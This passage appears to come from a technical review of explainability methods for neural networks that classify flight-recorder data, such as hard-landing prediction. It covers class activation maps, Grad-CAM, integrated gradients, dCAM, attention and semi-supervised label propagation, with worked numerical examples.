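Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little effect on their accuracy. It may matter more for flight data, where one class is rare. If one landing in 500 is hard and the network has no other information, the "hard" logit should be lower than the "normal" logit by the natural logarithm of 499, or about 6.2. The network can store this difference in its biases, which are not part of any moment's score. The map for "hard" could then be positive at every step of a landing classified as normal, because the evidence was too weak to outweigh the biases.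 Analysts should therefore see the bias next to the map, so they can tell whether the evidence was strong enough to change the prediction.

### When the network answers from its last step

Many TCN classifiers have no global average pooling. They compute the logit only from the filter outputs at the last step, T, which makes sense because only that step can draw on the end of the recording. But the logit is then no longer an average over time that can be divided among the moments of the flight, and formally all of it comes from the last step.

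An analyst can still multiply the final weights by the filter outputs at each earlier step and plot the results as a curve that looks like a class activation map. In a causal network, the curve's value at step t, plus the bias, is the logit the network would have produced if the recording had ended at t. The curve could therefore help an analyst see when the prediction formed, though a network trained only on complete recordings may give odd values early on. It does not show how much each moment added to the final answer. If the curve rises to 2 halfway through the approach and stays there, the later steps may have added nothing.

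To obtain a true class activation map, developers have to replace the last-step readout with global average pooling and retrain the network. Zhou and colleagues did something similar with three image networks, removing the final layers and retraining the rest. They reported that accuracy usually drops by 1–2%. But on the stricter measure, which counts only the network's top prediction, error rose by 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points for two of the networks and by 8.5 for the third, AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced that increase.

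The change may reduce accuracy less for time series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared nine kinds of network on 97 datasets, and the best two on average were the only two that end in global average pooling. Neither was a TCN, however, and averaging could weaken the signal of a very short event. In a recording of 81 steps, a burst at one step adds only 1/81 of its height to the average. Even if accuracy doesn't drop, the map explains the retrained network's answers, not those of the classifier the airline was using before, so the airline would have to switch to the new network and test it again.

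### A peak can come after its evidence

In a causal network, M(t) depends on every row from t − R + 1 to t, so a peak can come later than the evidence behind it but never earlier. With four blocks and one reading per second, a peak at touchdown can depend on readings from any point in the last minute of the flight. The invented landing has only nine rows, all within the last row's receptive field. If its map peaked two seconds before touchdown, an analyst might blame the pull on the control column at that moment, even though the network was responding to the push six seconds earlier.

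Some rows within the receptive field influence an output more than others. Each block offers ten routes from its input to its output, nine through combinations of filter positions and one through the shortcut. Four blocks therefore give 10,000 routes, and only one spans the full 60 steps. If every route carried equal weight, the average delay would be 27 steps. Training makes the weights unequal, so an analyst cannot correct a map by moving it back 27 seconds, but a lag of about that length would not be surprising.

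This problem was much smaller in the networks for which Wang and colleagues adapted the map. Their main network has three undilated layers with filters of 8, 5 and 3 points, so each value depends on only 14 steps. Such filters are normally centred, so the evidence lies within about seven steps of the peak. A TCN can use the same formula for its map, but the peaks are far less precise in time.

Good predictions and precise timing can also conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a TCN needs a receptive field long enough for its task, while other settings made relatively little difference. One of their networks, which recognised handwritten digits from sequences of 784 points, used eight blocks with filters of size 7. By the formula above, its receptive field is 3,061 steps, almost four times the length of the input, so a peak in its map could come from any earlier part of the sequence.

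The easiest remedy is to report each peak with its receptive field, as in "evidence between 62 and 2 seconds before touchdown". This is accurate but often too vague to be useful. Developers can also train several networks and, among those that predict well, keep the one with the shortest receptive field.

For flights that have already landed, developers can give up causality altogether. Centred filters split the receptive field evenly between past and future, so the evidence for a peak in the 61-step network lies at most 30 steps away instead of 60. *Efficient neural networks for real-time modeling of analog dynamic range compression* (2021) describes the delay this causes in live audio, where a centred TCN has to wait about 150 milliseconds for the future samples it needs. With finished flights there is no wait, because those samples are already recorded. If the task is prediction, the developer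 cuts off each recording at the moment of prediction before the network processes it, so the centred filters cannot use later data.

Recent classifiers show that such a network can keep its dilation. In *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification*, Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2024) combined dilated filters with ordinary padding, which centres the filters. They used class activation maps to explain how the network judged rehabilitation exercises. The basic version has 9,814 trainable weights and averaged 84.62% accuracy on a standard collection of datasets, compared with 84.91% for a leading network more than forty times its size.

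Centring narrows the search for the rows that produced a peak. To identify them, an analyst still has to go back to the input and either use a method that scores individual rows and parameters or alter the earlier rows and compute the map again.

### One set of probabilities, many maps

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so each class's map is partly undetermined. Suppose the four-step example has a second class, "normal", with weights of 0 and 0.5, and both biases are zero. Adding 0.5 to the second filter's weight in both classes changes the weights for "hard" from 0.5 and −0.25 to 0.5 and 0.25, and those for "normal" to 0 and 1.

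| Step | "Hard" before | "Normal" before | "Hard" after | "Normal" after | "Hard" minus "normal", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.6875 | 0.625 | 1.3125 | 1.25 | 0.0625 |

Both logits rise by 0.625, so the probability of "hard" stays at 0.52, and the two versions of the network would score the same on any test of accuracy. But in the "hard" map, step 1 changes from evidence against a hard landing to evidence for one.

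Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proved more generally that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can arbitrarily change the gradients of the logits, on which many explanations depend. They concluded that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tested this on a well-known image network. They summed the filter outputs at the top left corner of the picture, multiplied the total by ten and added the result to every logit. The probabilities did not change. But the heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method related to class activation maps that takes its filter weights from gradients, moved from the football or the dog to the empty corner.

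The peak in the corner does not reflect a fault in the network's answers. Lerma and Lucas distinguish this from the case where a network relies on a shortcut and the map correctly marks it. An analyst who sees an unexpected peak in the map of a single class therefore cannot be sure whether the network is relying on a shortcut or the map is misleading.

It is less clear how often this happens when nobody has tampered with the network. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training does not push a network to relate such common shifts systematically to the input. In the final layer, each training example changes the weights of all classes by amounts that add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the random component that the classes shared at the start unchanged. Many developers also penalise large weights,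 which gradually shrinks this component. With two classes, the "hard" map then approaches half the difference between the two maps, and its shape is reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also note that explanations from normally trained networks tend to look sensible, and leave the reason partly open. An analyst who does not know how a network was trained should still not assume that its maps are reliable.

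The safer object is the difference between the maps of two classes, in the last column of the table. Any shared component cancels out, and what remains has a clear meaning:

mean of the difference map + difference between the biases = ln(p(hard) / p(normal))

The difference map shows how each moment shifted the odds between "hard" and "normal". In the example, it shows that the first two steps favoured "normal" and that the network was almost undecided, neither of which is visible in the original "hard" map.

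With more than two classes, the analyst can subtract either the map of the most important competing class or the average of all the maps. No subtraction is needed when a network applies a sigmoid to each logit separately, as the network of Bleu Laine and colleagues does. Any change to such a logit changes the event's probability, so a single map already compares the event with its absence.

Lerma and Lucas instead recommend computing gradients from the probabilities after softmax, for reasons they had set out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). For two classes, the gradient of p(hard) gives the difference map multiplied by p(1 − p), apart from a constant. The map keeps the same shape, but its scores shrink as the network becomes more certain. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.05 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.001 at 0.999, so the maps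 of different flights are no longer on a common scale.

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference for another purpose, to separate similar classes, such as two species of blue bird that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. The ordinary map covers the blue body because blue raises the logit of both species. Finer-CAM first subtracts the weights of the similar class, so the map highlights the wings.

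By default, however, Finer-CAM subtracts only 60% of the rival class's weights, so 40% of any shared component remains. That is reasonable for birds, where showing some of the body helps the viewer see what the map refers to, but removing the softmax ambiguity requires subtracting the rival's weights in full. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the subtraction must come before any step that sets negative values to zero, because subtracting two finished maps gives a different result. Their measured gains were modest. On one set of bird pictures, hiding the highest-scoring 5% of each picture reduced the target's lead over the most similar class by 0.192 with Finer-CAM and by 0.174 with Grad-CAM. The measure also favours Finer-CAM, which is designed to find the features that separate those two classes.

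This ambiguity affects how earlier findings should be read. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared two networks that identify meat from its infrared spectrum, one with 97% accuracy and the other with 83%. The weaker network's maps marked a bump that appears in the spectra of both pork and turkey. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had failed to filter out a useless feature, which probably explained its errors. But the bump would not affect the choice between pork and turkey if it raised both logits equally, and the difference between the pork and turkey maps would have shown whether it did.

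### Maps of wrong answers

The derivation of the map does not use the correct answer. When a network mistakes a normal landing for a hard one, the map divides the "hard" logit among the moments of the flight just as exactly as it does for a correct prediction. If the biases are equal, the difference map of every flight that the network calls "hard" has a positive average, so at least one moment always has a positive value.

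In *Convolutional Neural Network Architecture for Classification of Aircraft Engines Flight Time Series* (2021), Bay and Bisot tried to predict which of six causes had led airlines to remove an engine for overhaul. They used Safran's records of 1,367 removed engines, with sensor readings from each engine's last 500 flights. They trained one network per cause and combined the results, which gave the right cause in 42.3% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

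For an engine removed because its performance had declined, the map from the performance network marked the long period in which a performance reading had been low. The map from the network for external events, such as swallowing a bird, marked a sudden shift near the end of the same recording. Both maps are physically sensible, as Bay and Bisot say, but the second supports a plausible explanation that was wrong. In their tests, the system misclassified about two in twenty performance removals as external events, and an engineer who saw only the map for the predicted cause would have had little reason to object. The maps also describe only part of the system, because further layers and a separate classifier produce the final answer.

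Rescaling the scores in a map can make this worse. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) rescales the scores in its maps of human movements to run from 0 to 1. Doing the same to the "hard" map in the example turns −0.5, 0, 1.25 and 2 into 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1. The peak now has the highest possible score, although the network gives "hard" a probability of only 0.52. Step 1, which was evidence against a hard landing, now seems to have no effect, and step 2, which had no effect, now looks like weak evidence for a hard landing.

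An analyst can avoid much of this by keeping the original values, with their signs, on one scale for all flights and by printing the probability beside each map. Drawing the maps of other likely classes also helps. Zhou and colleagues did this for a photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" marked the round upper part, and the map for "palace" marked the flat part below. A viewer who compares the two can see what each answer is based on and judge which is better supported. The difference map combines this comparison of two classes into a single curve.

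Class activation maps don't show whether a particular prediction is right. With a false-alarm rate like that of Bleu Laine and colleagues' model, about one alarm map in five would explain an event that did not happen. After checking past alarms against the flight recordings, an airline could compare the maps of correct alarms with those of false ones. If the two groups look alike, a convincing map is no reason to believe the next alarm. If the maps of false alarms tend to peak in a different phase of the approach, that difference gives analysts some information about where the network goes wrong. For a hard landing that the network missed, the map for "hard" is more useful than the map for the predicted class, because it shows which moments contributed most towards an alarm and which counted against it.

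## Which flight parameters drove the prediction

Suppose the class activation map for the invented landing peaks about seven seconds before touchdown. An instructor who wants to discuss the landing with the pilot needs to know whether the network responded to the control column, the pitch or the rate of descent. The map cannot show this because it has only one value per moment, with no separate values for the parameters. To score the parameters, researchers have split the network into branches, followed gradients back to the input, shuffled the parameters, or built importance scores into the model.

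### Where the network mixes the parameters

A filter in the first layer covers every parameter at once but passes on a single number for each moment:

output(t) = ReLU(c + sum over parameters p and filter positions i of f(p, i) × x_p(t − i·d))

Here c is a constant and d is the dilation. Suppose c is 0 and a filter that reads a single time step gives a weight of 1 to both rate of descent and nose-down pitch, each rescaled so that 0 is average. The filter outputs 3 whether the rate of descent is 3 and the pitch is 0, or the reverse. Later layers receive only the 3. A class activation map uses the outputs of the last layer, so it cannot recover how much each parameter contributed.

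*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) uses recordings of two badminton strokes, each made up of six signals, to illustrate the problem. The class activation map marked the same stretch of time across all six signals, so it showed when the stroke was distinctive but not which aspect of the movement made it so.

### Separate branches

One remedy is to process groups of parameters in separate networks and combine the results at the end. *IMTCN* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind CurveCluster+, does this for flight recordings, using several TCNs because recorders sample parameters at different rates. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes A320 recordings in which vertical speed, airspeed and throttle position have one reading per second, roll angle has two, pitch and radio height have four, and the pilots'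 control inputs and vertical acceleration have eight. With a TCN for each rate, developers don't have to discard fast readings or pad out slow ones to fit everything into one table.

If each branch ends in global average pooling and the final layer adds the branches together, the logit splits exactly:

logit = b + sum over branches of (mean over time of that branch's map)

For example, the "hard" logit exceeded the "normal" logit by 3 in the earlier prediction with a probability of 0.95. If the biases are equal, the control inputs might account for 1.8 of this difference, pitch and height for 0.9, and the once-a-second parameters for 0.3. Each branch also has its own map over time.

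But a separate branch for each sampling rate narrows the explanation only to a group of parameters. The once-a-second branch would contain at least 17 of the parameters in Xu and colleagues' table, from vertical speed to wind direction, and its filters would mix them as before. To single out vertical speed, the model would also have to separate the parameters within that branch. Li and colleagues report that IMTCN can pinpoint individual parameters and when they mattered, using an adapted class activation map, but the paper's abstract does not describe the adaptation.

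They tested IMTCN on 37,943 A320 flights in three tasks: classifying exceedances, predicting them two seconds ahead, and predicting them four seconds ahead. The abstract reports that IMTCN outperformed the baselines, but gives no scores, and that case studies showed "superb interpretability". The two lead times are a useful test because the flare in the invented landing starts between them, three seconds before touchdown.

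Xu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on IMTCN, later tested it on a much smaller dataset. Out of 37,929 A320 flights, they found 282 that touched down at 1.5 g or more, and added 422 normal ones. IMTCN classified 66.0% of the test flights correctly, compared with 77.3% for a plain convolutional network. Its precision was 0.56 and its recall 0.68. Xu and colleagues attribute the weak result to the separate TCNs, which have many weights and so need more training data. They also resampled all parameters to four readings per second. If they did this for IMTCN too, they removed the differences in sampling rate that its branches were designed for. The result is therefore weak evidence of how IMTCN performs on the full dataset, but an airline with only a few hundred labelled flights would probably have difficulty using it.

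Another drawback of separation is that, if the branches join only after pooling, the network cannot detect whether patterns in different branches occurred at the same time. A pilot who closes the throttle during the flare and one who closes it five seconds earlier can produce the same averages. Boniol and colleagues tested full separation, using filters that read one parameter at a time. On public datasets, this lowered the accuracy of a standard convolutional network by 0.05 on average. They also examined MTEX-CNN, which processes parameters separately at first and combines them in later layers. It was about as accurate as the fully separated network and also failed to identify features that involve several parameters.

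### Following gradients back to the input

A gradient measures how much the output changes when one number inside the network changes slightly. Grad-CAM uses gradients in place of the final layer's weights. For a logit y and filter outputs A_k(t), it computes

α_k = (1/T) × sum over t of ∂y/∂A_k(t)

map(t) = ReLU(sum over k of α_k × A_k(t))

In a network with global average pooling, y changes by w_k/T for each unit of A_k(t) at every time step, so each α_k equals w_k/T. The sum inside the ReLU is then M(t)/T, which is each moment's contribution in the ordinary class activation map. For the earlier four-step example, Grad-CAM gives 0, 0, 0.3125 and 0.5. These add up to 0.8125 rather than the logit of 0.6875 because the ReLU removes the evidence against "hard" at step 1.

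Grad-CAM can also be applied, without retraining, to a TCN that computes its answer from the last step. But the gradient is then w_k at that step and zero at all others, so α_k is again w_k/T. The resulting map is the curve of provisional answers from the previous section, scaled and with the negative values removed, and it has the same limitation.

Grad-CAM does not by itself separate the parameters either. In MathWorks' software tutorial, *Interpret Deep Learning Time-Series Classifications Using Grad-CAM*, it scores time steps. This makes *IATCN* (Song, Sun and Li, 2025) harder to interpret. Song, Sun and Li combined a TCN with attention, which learns how much weight to give different parts of the input, and used Grad-CAM to explain the model's predictions of hard landings and tail-strike risk on 37,904 A320 flights. The abstract, listed on a co-author's website as submitted in 2025, reports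 better predictions than earlier models and displays of each parameter's importance, but gives no scores. Grad-CAM can produce such displays if the layer it uses keeps the parameters apart. Otherwise, the parameter scores must come from another source, such as the attention weights, and would need a different interpretation.

Going all the way back to the input solves the problem directly, because the table still has one column per parameter there. The simplest version takes the size of the gradient for each cell:

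score(t, p) = |∂y/∂x_p(t)|

This measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. If the descent is already so steep that the network is certain of a hard landing, a slightly steeper one changes nothing, and the decisive parameter gets a score near zero. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline input x′ and averaging the gradient along a straight line to the real input x:

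score(t, p) = (x_p(t) − x′_p(t)) × average of ∂y/∂x_p(t) along the line

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real flight and the baseline. In occlusion, the analyst replaces a column or a stretch of time with a constant and measures how far the probability falls, which requires no gradients.

In *LiteInception*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared all of these with Grad-CAM on recordings from Cessna 172s at a flight school. Their network identified which of 19 faults an aircraft had before maintenance with 77.00% accuracy. For each fault, they took 30 correctly classified flights, averaged the scores and listed the five of the 15 sensors that scored highest under each method. They treated a sensor as reliable if it appeared in all four lists.

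For an oil cooler needing maintenance, the four methods' lists of five sensors had three in common: two cylinder-head temperatures and the main battery's current. But for ten of the 19 faults the lists shared at most one sensor, and for two of those, both in the engine's air intake, they shared none. On average the lists shared about 1.5 sensors, well above the 0.19 expected from four random lists of five. But this agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because all four methods examine the same network and three rely on gradients.

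The methods differed even more in which parts of the flight they marked as important. For cracked or failed cylinders, occlusion marked the stretch from 12% to 22% of the flight, while the plain gradient marked 41% to 90%. An engineer using only one method would have missed the stretch marked by the other. Wei and colleagues suggest the early stretch could be used for early warning, but it could also be an artifact of the occlusion method.

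They rescaled every sensor to run from 0 to 1 and used zero as the baseline for integrated gradients, so the baseline is a flight with every sensor at its minimum. A sensor that normally reads near the top of its range therefore has a large multiplier in its score, whether or not its reading is unusual. Their formula for Grad-CAM gives one value per moment, yet they also report Grad-CAM scores for individual sensors without explaining how they obtained them.

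### Shuffling the parameters

Boniol and colleagues designed dCAM to let the network combine parameters and still give each one its own score. It works in five steps, shown here for vertical speed, pitch and throttle:

1. Copy the recording into three rows, each with all three parameters in a shifted order: vertical speed, pitch, throttle; then pitch, throttle, vertical speed; then throttle, vertical speed, pitch.
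2. Train a network whose filters span one whole row at a time, so that they can combine the parameters. A class activation map then has a score for each row at each moment.
3. Rearrange the parameters at random, build the rows again and recompute the map with the same trained network. Boniol and colleagues repeat this 100 times.
4. For each parameter and each position, average the scores of all rows in which the parameter occupied that position.
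5. Calculate how much each parameter's averages vary between positions, and multiply this variance by the overall average score for that moment.

The method relies on the filters having fixed weights for each position. If a parameter matters, moving it to a different position should change the score. Suppose a row scores 2.6 at one moment when vertical speed is in second position, and 0.2 otherwise. The averages over all possible orders are then as follows.

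| Parameter | First position | Second position | Third position | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.28 |
| Pitch | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| Throttle | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.32 |

The overall average is 1, so the variances are also the final scores. Vertical speed correctly ranks first. Pitch and throttle have no effect in this example but still score 0.32, because vertical speed cannot be in second position when one of them is there. This spillover shrinks quickly as parameters are added, and with 32, an irrelevant parameter would score about a thousandth as much as the relevant one.

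A variance is never negative, so the scores do not show whether vertical speed counted for or against a hard landing, and they do not add up to the logit. The network also has to process orders that were not in its training data. Boniol and colleagues suggest roughly gauging the quality of the explanation by the share of shuffled versions that the network still classifies correctly.

Boniol and colleagues' networks were slightly more accurate than the ordinary versions in two of the three designs they adapted. dCAM needs global average pooling and equal sampling rates, so a developer would have to resample A320 data first. Its main drawback for flight recordings is the amount of computation. By their formulas, the computation per pass grows with the square of the number of parameters. For the 58 columns that Bleu Laine and colleagues used, 100 shuffles would take about 5,800 times as much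 computation as one pass through an ordinary network. That is practical for a few flights under investigation, but much less so for every landing of a fleet.

### Models that produce their own scores

Other models compute importance scores as part of the prediction. *TSEM* (2022) calls these explanations "ante-hoc", unlike post-hoc methods such as class activation maps, which analyse a model's output afterwards.

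DT-MIL, which Vijay Janakiraman published in 2018, is an early example in aviation. Only the flight as a whole has a label, but a recurrent network scores every time step and the model derives the flight's score from those scores. They show an analyst when the risk rose, but not which parameter was responsible.

Most later models use attention. The network computes a relevance score for each step, converts these scores into weights a_t with softmax, and uses the weights to average its internal values h_t:

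summary = sum over t of a_t × h_t

The same calculation works across parameters. Shang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to both time and parameters in *A Dual Two-Stage Attention-based Model for interpretable hard landing prediction*. Their model has two parallel parts, one that encodes the recording by time and another that encodes it by parameter. They report better precision and recall than earlier models on 37,920 flights. *Fine-Grained Time and Hidden Feature Learning for Interpretable Hard Landing Prediction* adds a learned table of links between parameters, intended to reveal parameters that affect a hard landing indirectly.

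*MultiSafe* (Huang, Shang and Li, 2025) predicted several events at once, using 37,518 A320 flights. Pilots can face a trade-off between such events. For example, pulling up harder before touchdown slows the descent but raises the risk of a tail strike. MultiSafe therefore uses a component called a gating network to learn separate parameter weights for each event, and uses attention for the timing. A single ranking of parameters for "unsafe landing" would hide how their importance differs between events.

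Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that the attention weights of networks that classify text often agreed poorly with gradients, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention together with its other weights, so changing the attention alone, one example at a time, proves little. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

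A gate value may not show how much a parameter affected the prediction, because the next layer can rescale the result. If a gate multiplies pitch by 0.8 and the next layer multiplies the result by 1, the effect is the same as with a gate of 0.2 and a weight of 4. Ranking parameters by gate value alone would place pitch high in the first network and low in the second. Attention weights that cannot be negative also don't show whether a parameter raised or lowered the risk. In addition, h_t may already combine several parameters and earlier moments before attention is applied. An airline with an attention model can at least compute integrated gradients on the same network to check whether they identify the same parameters.

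Xu and colleagues object, more practically, that experts still have to translate maps and weights into an account of what the pilot did. Their system, FlightLLM, uses a language model to write that account. FlightLLM summarises the last 30 seconds of a flight in features such as the time from 20 feet to touchdown, and labels each from "extremely low" to "extremely high". The language model also receives two similar past landings and a conventional classifier's prediction, then returns its own prediction with reasons. For one hard landing, it cited the 2.25 seconds between 20 feet and touchdown and suggested that the flare had been late or missing. The recorded curves supported a late flare.

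The text described the landing correctly, but that doesn't show that the late flare led the language model to its answer, because the prompt included the classifier's answer. When that answer was removed, the language model's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 75.2%. Three language models also identified vertical speed, pitch and flare timing as the most important parameters, but they had all received the same features, descriptions and hints, so their agreement adds little evidence.

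### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they score, what kind of network they need and how much computation they take.

| Method | Output | Requirements | Computation per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | Signed score per moment; adds up to the logit, apart from the bias | Global average pooling | One pass |
| Separate branches | Signed score per branch and moment | A network built with branches; enough training data | One pass |
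| Grad-CAM | Positive score per moment | Access to gradients | One pass forward and one back |
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity per parameter and moment | Access to gradients | One pass forward and one back |
| Integrated gradients | Signed score per parameter and moment; adds up to the change from the baseline | Access to gradients; a sensible baseline | 51 passes forward and back in LiteInception |
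| Occlusion | Change in probability per parameter or stretch of time | A sensible replacement value | One pass per column or stretch |
| dCAM | Unsigned score per parameter and moment | A network built for it, with global average pooling; equal sampling rates | 100 passes over an enlarged input |
| Attention or gates | Weight per moment, per parameter or both | A network built with them | One pass |

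Integrated gradients are a reasonable first choice for an existing network. They need no retraining, they keep the sign of each contribution, and an analyst can check the contributions' total. The baseline should be a typical normal landing rather than all zeros, unless zero represents the average. A developer starting from scratch could instead give the network a separate branch for each group of parameters that an instructor would discuss together, such as control inputs or engine power, and measure how much this reduces accuracy.

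### When two parameters carry the same information

Even an exact method can give a misleading ranking if two parameters move together, as pitch and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) can. With level wings and in still air, angle of attack roughly equals pitch plus the angle of descent. On a steady three-degree approach, the two therefore differ by a constant three degrees, and after rescaling their values are practically identical.

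Suppose both have a rescaled value of 2 in some landing. Four simple networks could then give the same answer.

| Network | Weight for pitch | Weight for angle of attack | Credit to pitch | Credit to angle of attack | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

Each attribution correctly describes its own network, but an analyst using network A would conclude that pitch was decisive, while one using network B would conclude that it was irrelevant. The network that training produces depends on details such as the random starting weights. A penalty on large weights favours network C, because spreading the weight evenly gives the smallest sum of squares.

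The data can separate pitch from angle of attack only where the two diverge. In the invented landing, pitch falls by 1.5 degrees between eight and five seconds before touchdown. At a ground speed of 135 knots in still air, the descent meanwhile steepens from about 3.1 to 4.0 degrees, so angle of attack falls by only about 0.7 degrees. If few training flights contain such a push, training does little to favor one parameter over the other. Chen, Lin and Cai (2025), in *Flight Parameter Exceedance Classification for Aircraft State Monitoring via Data-Augmented Self-Attention*, used gradients to identify pitch angle, angle of attack and altitude as the critical variables in a model of landing exceedances. Their model was 97% accurate on open datasets, but that accuracy does not show how much each angle contributed to the predictions.

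Retraining without one of the columns also does not show which parameter drove the original prediction. If accuracy stays the same after a developer removes pitch, the new network may be using angle of attack instead.

Flight recordings contain many pairs of overlapping parameters. Xu and colleagues' 32 parameters include two radio heights, two altitudes, two throttle levers and two engine speeds. If height should get a credit of 1.2 and pitch 0.8, but the two radio heights split height's credit equally, each gets 0.6 and pitch ranks first. The summary features of FlightLLM overlap in the same way. Falling 20 feet in 2.25 seconds means an average descent of 533 feet a minute, so flare timing and vertical speed partly measure the same thing.

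Analysts can reduce the problem by adding up the scores of related parameters before ranking them. This works for signed contributions, where the pair totals 2 in all four networks in the table, but not for gradient size, where the pair totals 3 in network D and 1 in the others. Developers can also remove redundant columns before training. Wei and colleagues cut their sensors from 23 to 15, partly for this reason, and accuracy rose from 69.7% to 77.6%. The columns they removed included engine speed, so their rankings cannot show whether it would have mattered.

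Grouping helps less when a change in one parameter causes a change in the next. For example, the pilot pushes the control column, the nose drops, and the descent steepens a moment later. A network can predict a hard landing from any of the three, but the explanation may attribute the prediction entirely to vertical speed because it changes last and is closest to the outcome. If vertical speed ranks first for the invented landing, the instructor should still check the control column in the preceding seconds before deciding whether the pilot or the wind steepened the descent.

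## Explaining a flight by the flights it resembles

An instructor may not know what kind of event a landing represents, even with a reliable ranking of parameters. Its nearest neighbours in latent space can help identify the event. If experts labelled most of them as approaches flown too fast, the new flight is probably one too.

This works only if the neighbours have labels, and few flights do. Memarzadeh and colleagues designed RESAD (Robust and Explainable Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection), published in 2022, for this situation. "Semi-supervised" means the network learns from a few labelled flights and many unlabelled ones.

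### The flights and the network

The NASA team prepared recordings of 30,522 approaches flown by one airline. Each lasts 160 seconds and ends shortly after the aircraft descends through 500 feet. The recordings fall into four classes, and no recording has more than one kind of anomaly, which makes the results easier to check.

| Class | Meaning | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None of the three anomalies below | 66.7% | 20,360 |
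| Speed | Airspeed deviates from the target for landing | 22.9% | 6,990 |
| Path | Descent deviates significantly from the glide slope | 7.2% | 2,200 |
| Control | Flaps extend late | 3.2% | 980 |

RESAD has three parts. The encoder uses convolution filters to reduce each recording to 256 numbers, its latent vector. The decoder rebuilds the recording from those numbers, as in an autoencoder. The classifier, a small network, reads the same 256 numbers and gives a probability for each class. Training adjusts all three parts together to reduce a single quantity, the loss:

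loss = w_c × classification + w_e × clustering + w_r × reconstruction

The weights w set how much each term counts. The classification term uses only labelled flights and equals −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. This term is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and rises to 2.30 when p is 0.1. The reconstruction term uses every flight and measures how much the decoder's copy differs from the recording.

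The clustering term also uses every flight, and it is why the name includes the word "explainable". It pulls flights of the same class together in latent space and pushes different classes apart. For unlabelled flights, this requires first estimating their classes.

### How labels spread from flight to flight

The NASA team took the clustering term from Kamnitsas, Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Supervised Learning via Compact Latent Space Clustering*, who developed it for images. Their method takes a batch of labelled and unlabelled examples and computes the similarity of each pair from their latent vectors, z:

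A_ij = exp(z_i · z_j)

H_ij = A_ij / sum over k of A_ik

H_ij is the share of example i's total similarity that comes from example j. In one step of label propagation, an unlabelled example takes the average of the other examples' class probabilities, weighted by these shares.

Suppose an unlabelled flight has a share of 0.8 with a known speed anomaly and 0.2 with a known nominal flight. Its probability of being a speed anomaly is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and its probability of being nominal is 0.2. This calculation requires the final shares, because similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 before exponentiation would give shares of 0.65 and 0.35.

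Unlabelled flights also influence one another. Suppose flights A and B have no labels and the similarities, after exponentiation, are as follows.

| | Known speed anomaly | Known nominal flight | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 8 | 2 | – | 10 |
| Flight B | 1 | 4 | 10 | – |

The table omits each flight's similarity to itself, which does not affect the final result. Based only on the two labelled flights, A has a probability of 0.8 of being a speed anomaly and B has 0.2. But A and B resemble each other more than they resemble either labelled flight. After enough steps, the probabilities settle at 0.65 for A and 0.5 for B. B's probability rises because B resembles A, even though B is more like the nominal flight than the labelled anomaly.

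The labelled flights keep their labels throughout, and a formula gives the settled values without repeating the steps:

Φ_U = (I − H_UU)^(−1) × H_UL × Y_L

Y_L contains the known labels, and Φ_U contains the estimated probabilities for the unlabelled flights. H_UL contains the shares that unlabelled flights have with labelled ones, and H_UU contains the shares that unlabelled flights have with one another. I is the identity matrix.

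Propagation alone does not move any flight in latent space. For that, Kamnitsas and colleagues define a target for each share:

T_ij = sum over classes c of φ_ic × φ_jc / m_c

Here φ_ic is the probability that example i belongs to class c, and m_c is the sum of these probabilities over the batch. If a batch contains ten flights that are certain to be speed anomalies, each should have a share of 0.1 with every flight in that group, including itself, and a share of zero with all other flights. The clustering term is the average of −T_ij × ln(H_ij), and training reduces it by bringing the actual shares, H_ij, closer to the target shares, T_ij.

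They extend this to chains of several steps from one example to the next, so that training shrinks a long, thin group along its length instead of splitting it. Chains of three to six steps reduced the error on image tests by a further 5–25% in most settings. RESAD uses chains of three steps.

The NASA team describes its similarity measure as cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. But the formula in its follow-up paper, *Novel Active Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Aviation* (Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues), is a dot product, which also depends on their lengths. A flight with a long vector can have the largest dot product with a new flight without being the closest to it, so a list of neighbours given to an analyst should state the measure used.

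### Few labels, similar accuracy, different neighbours

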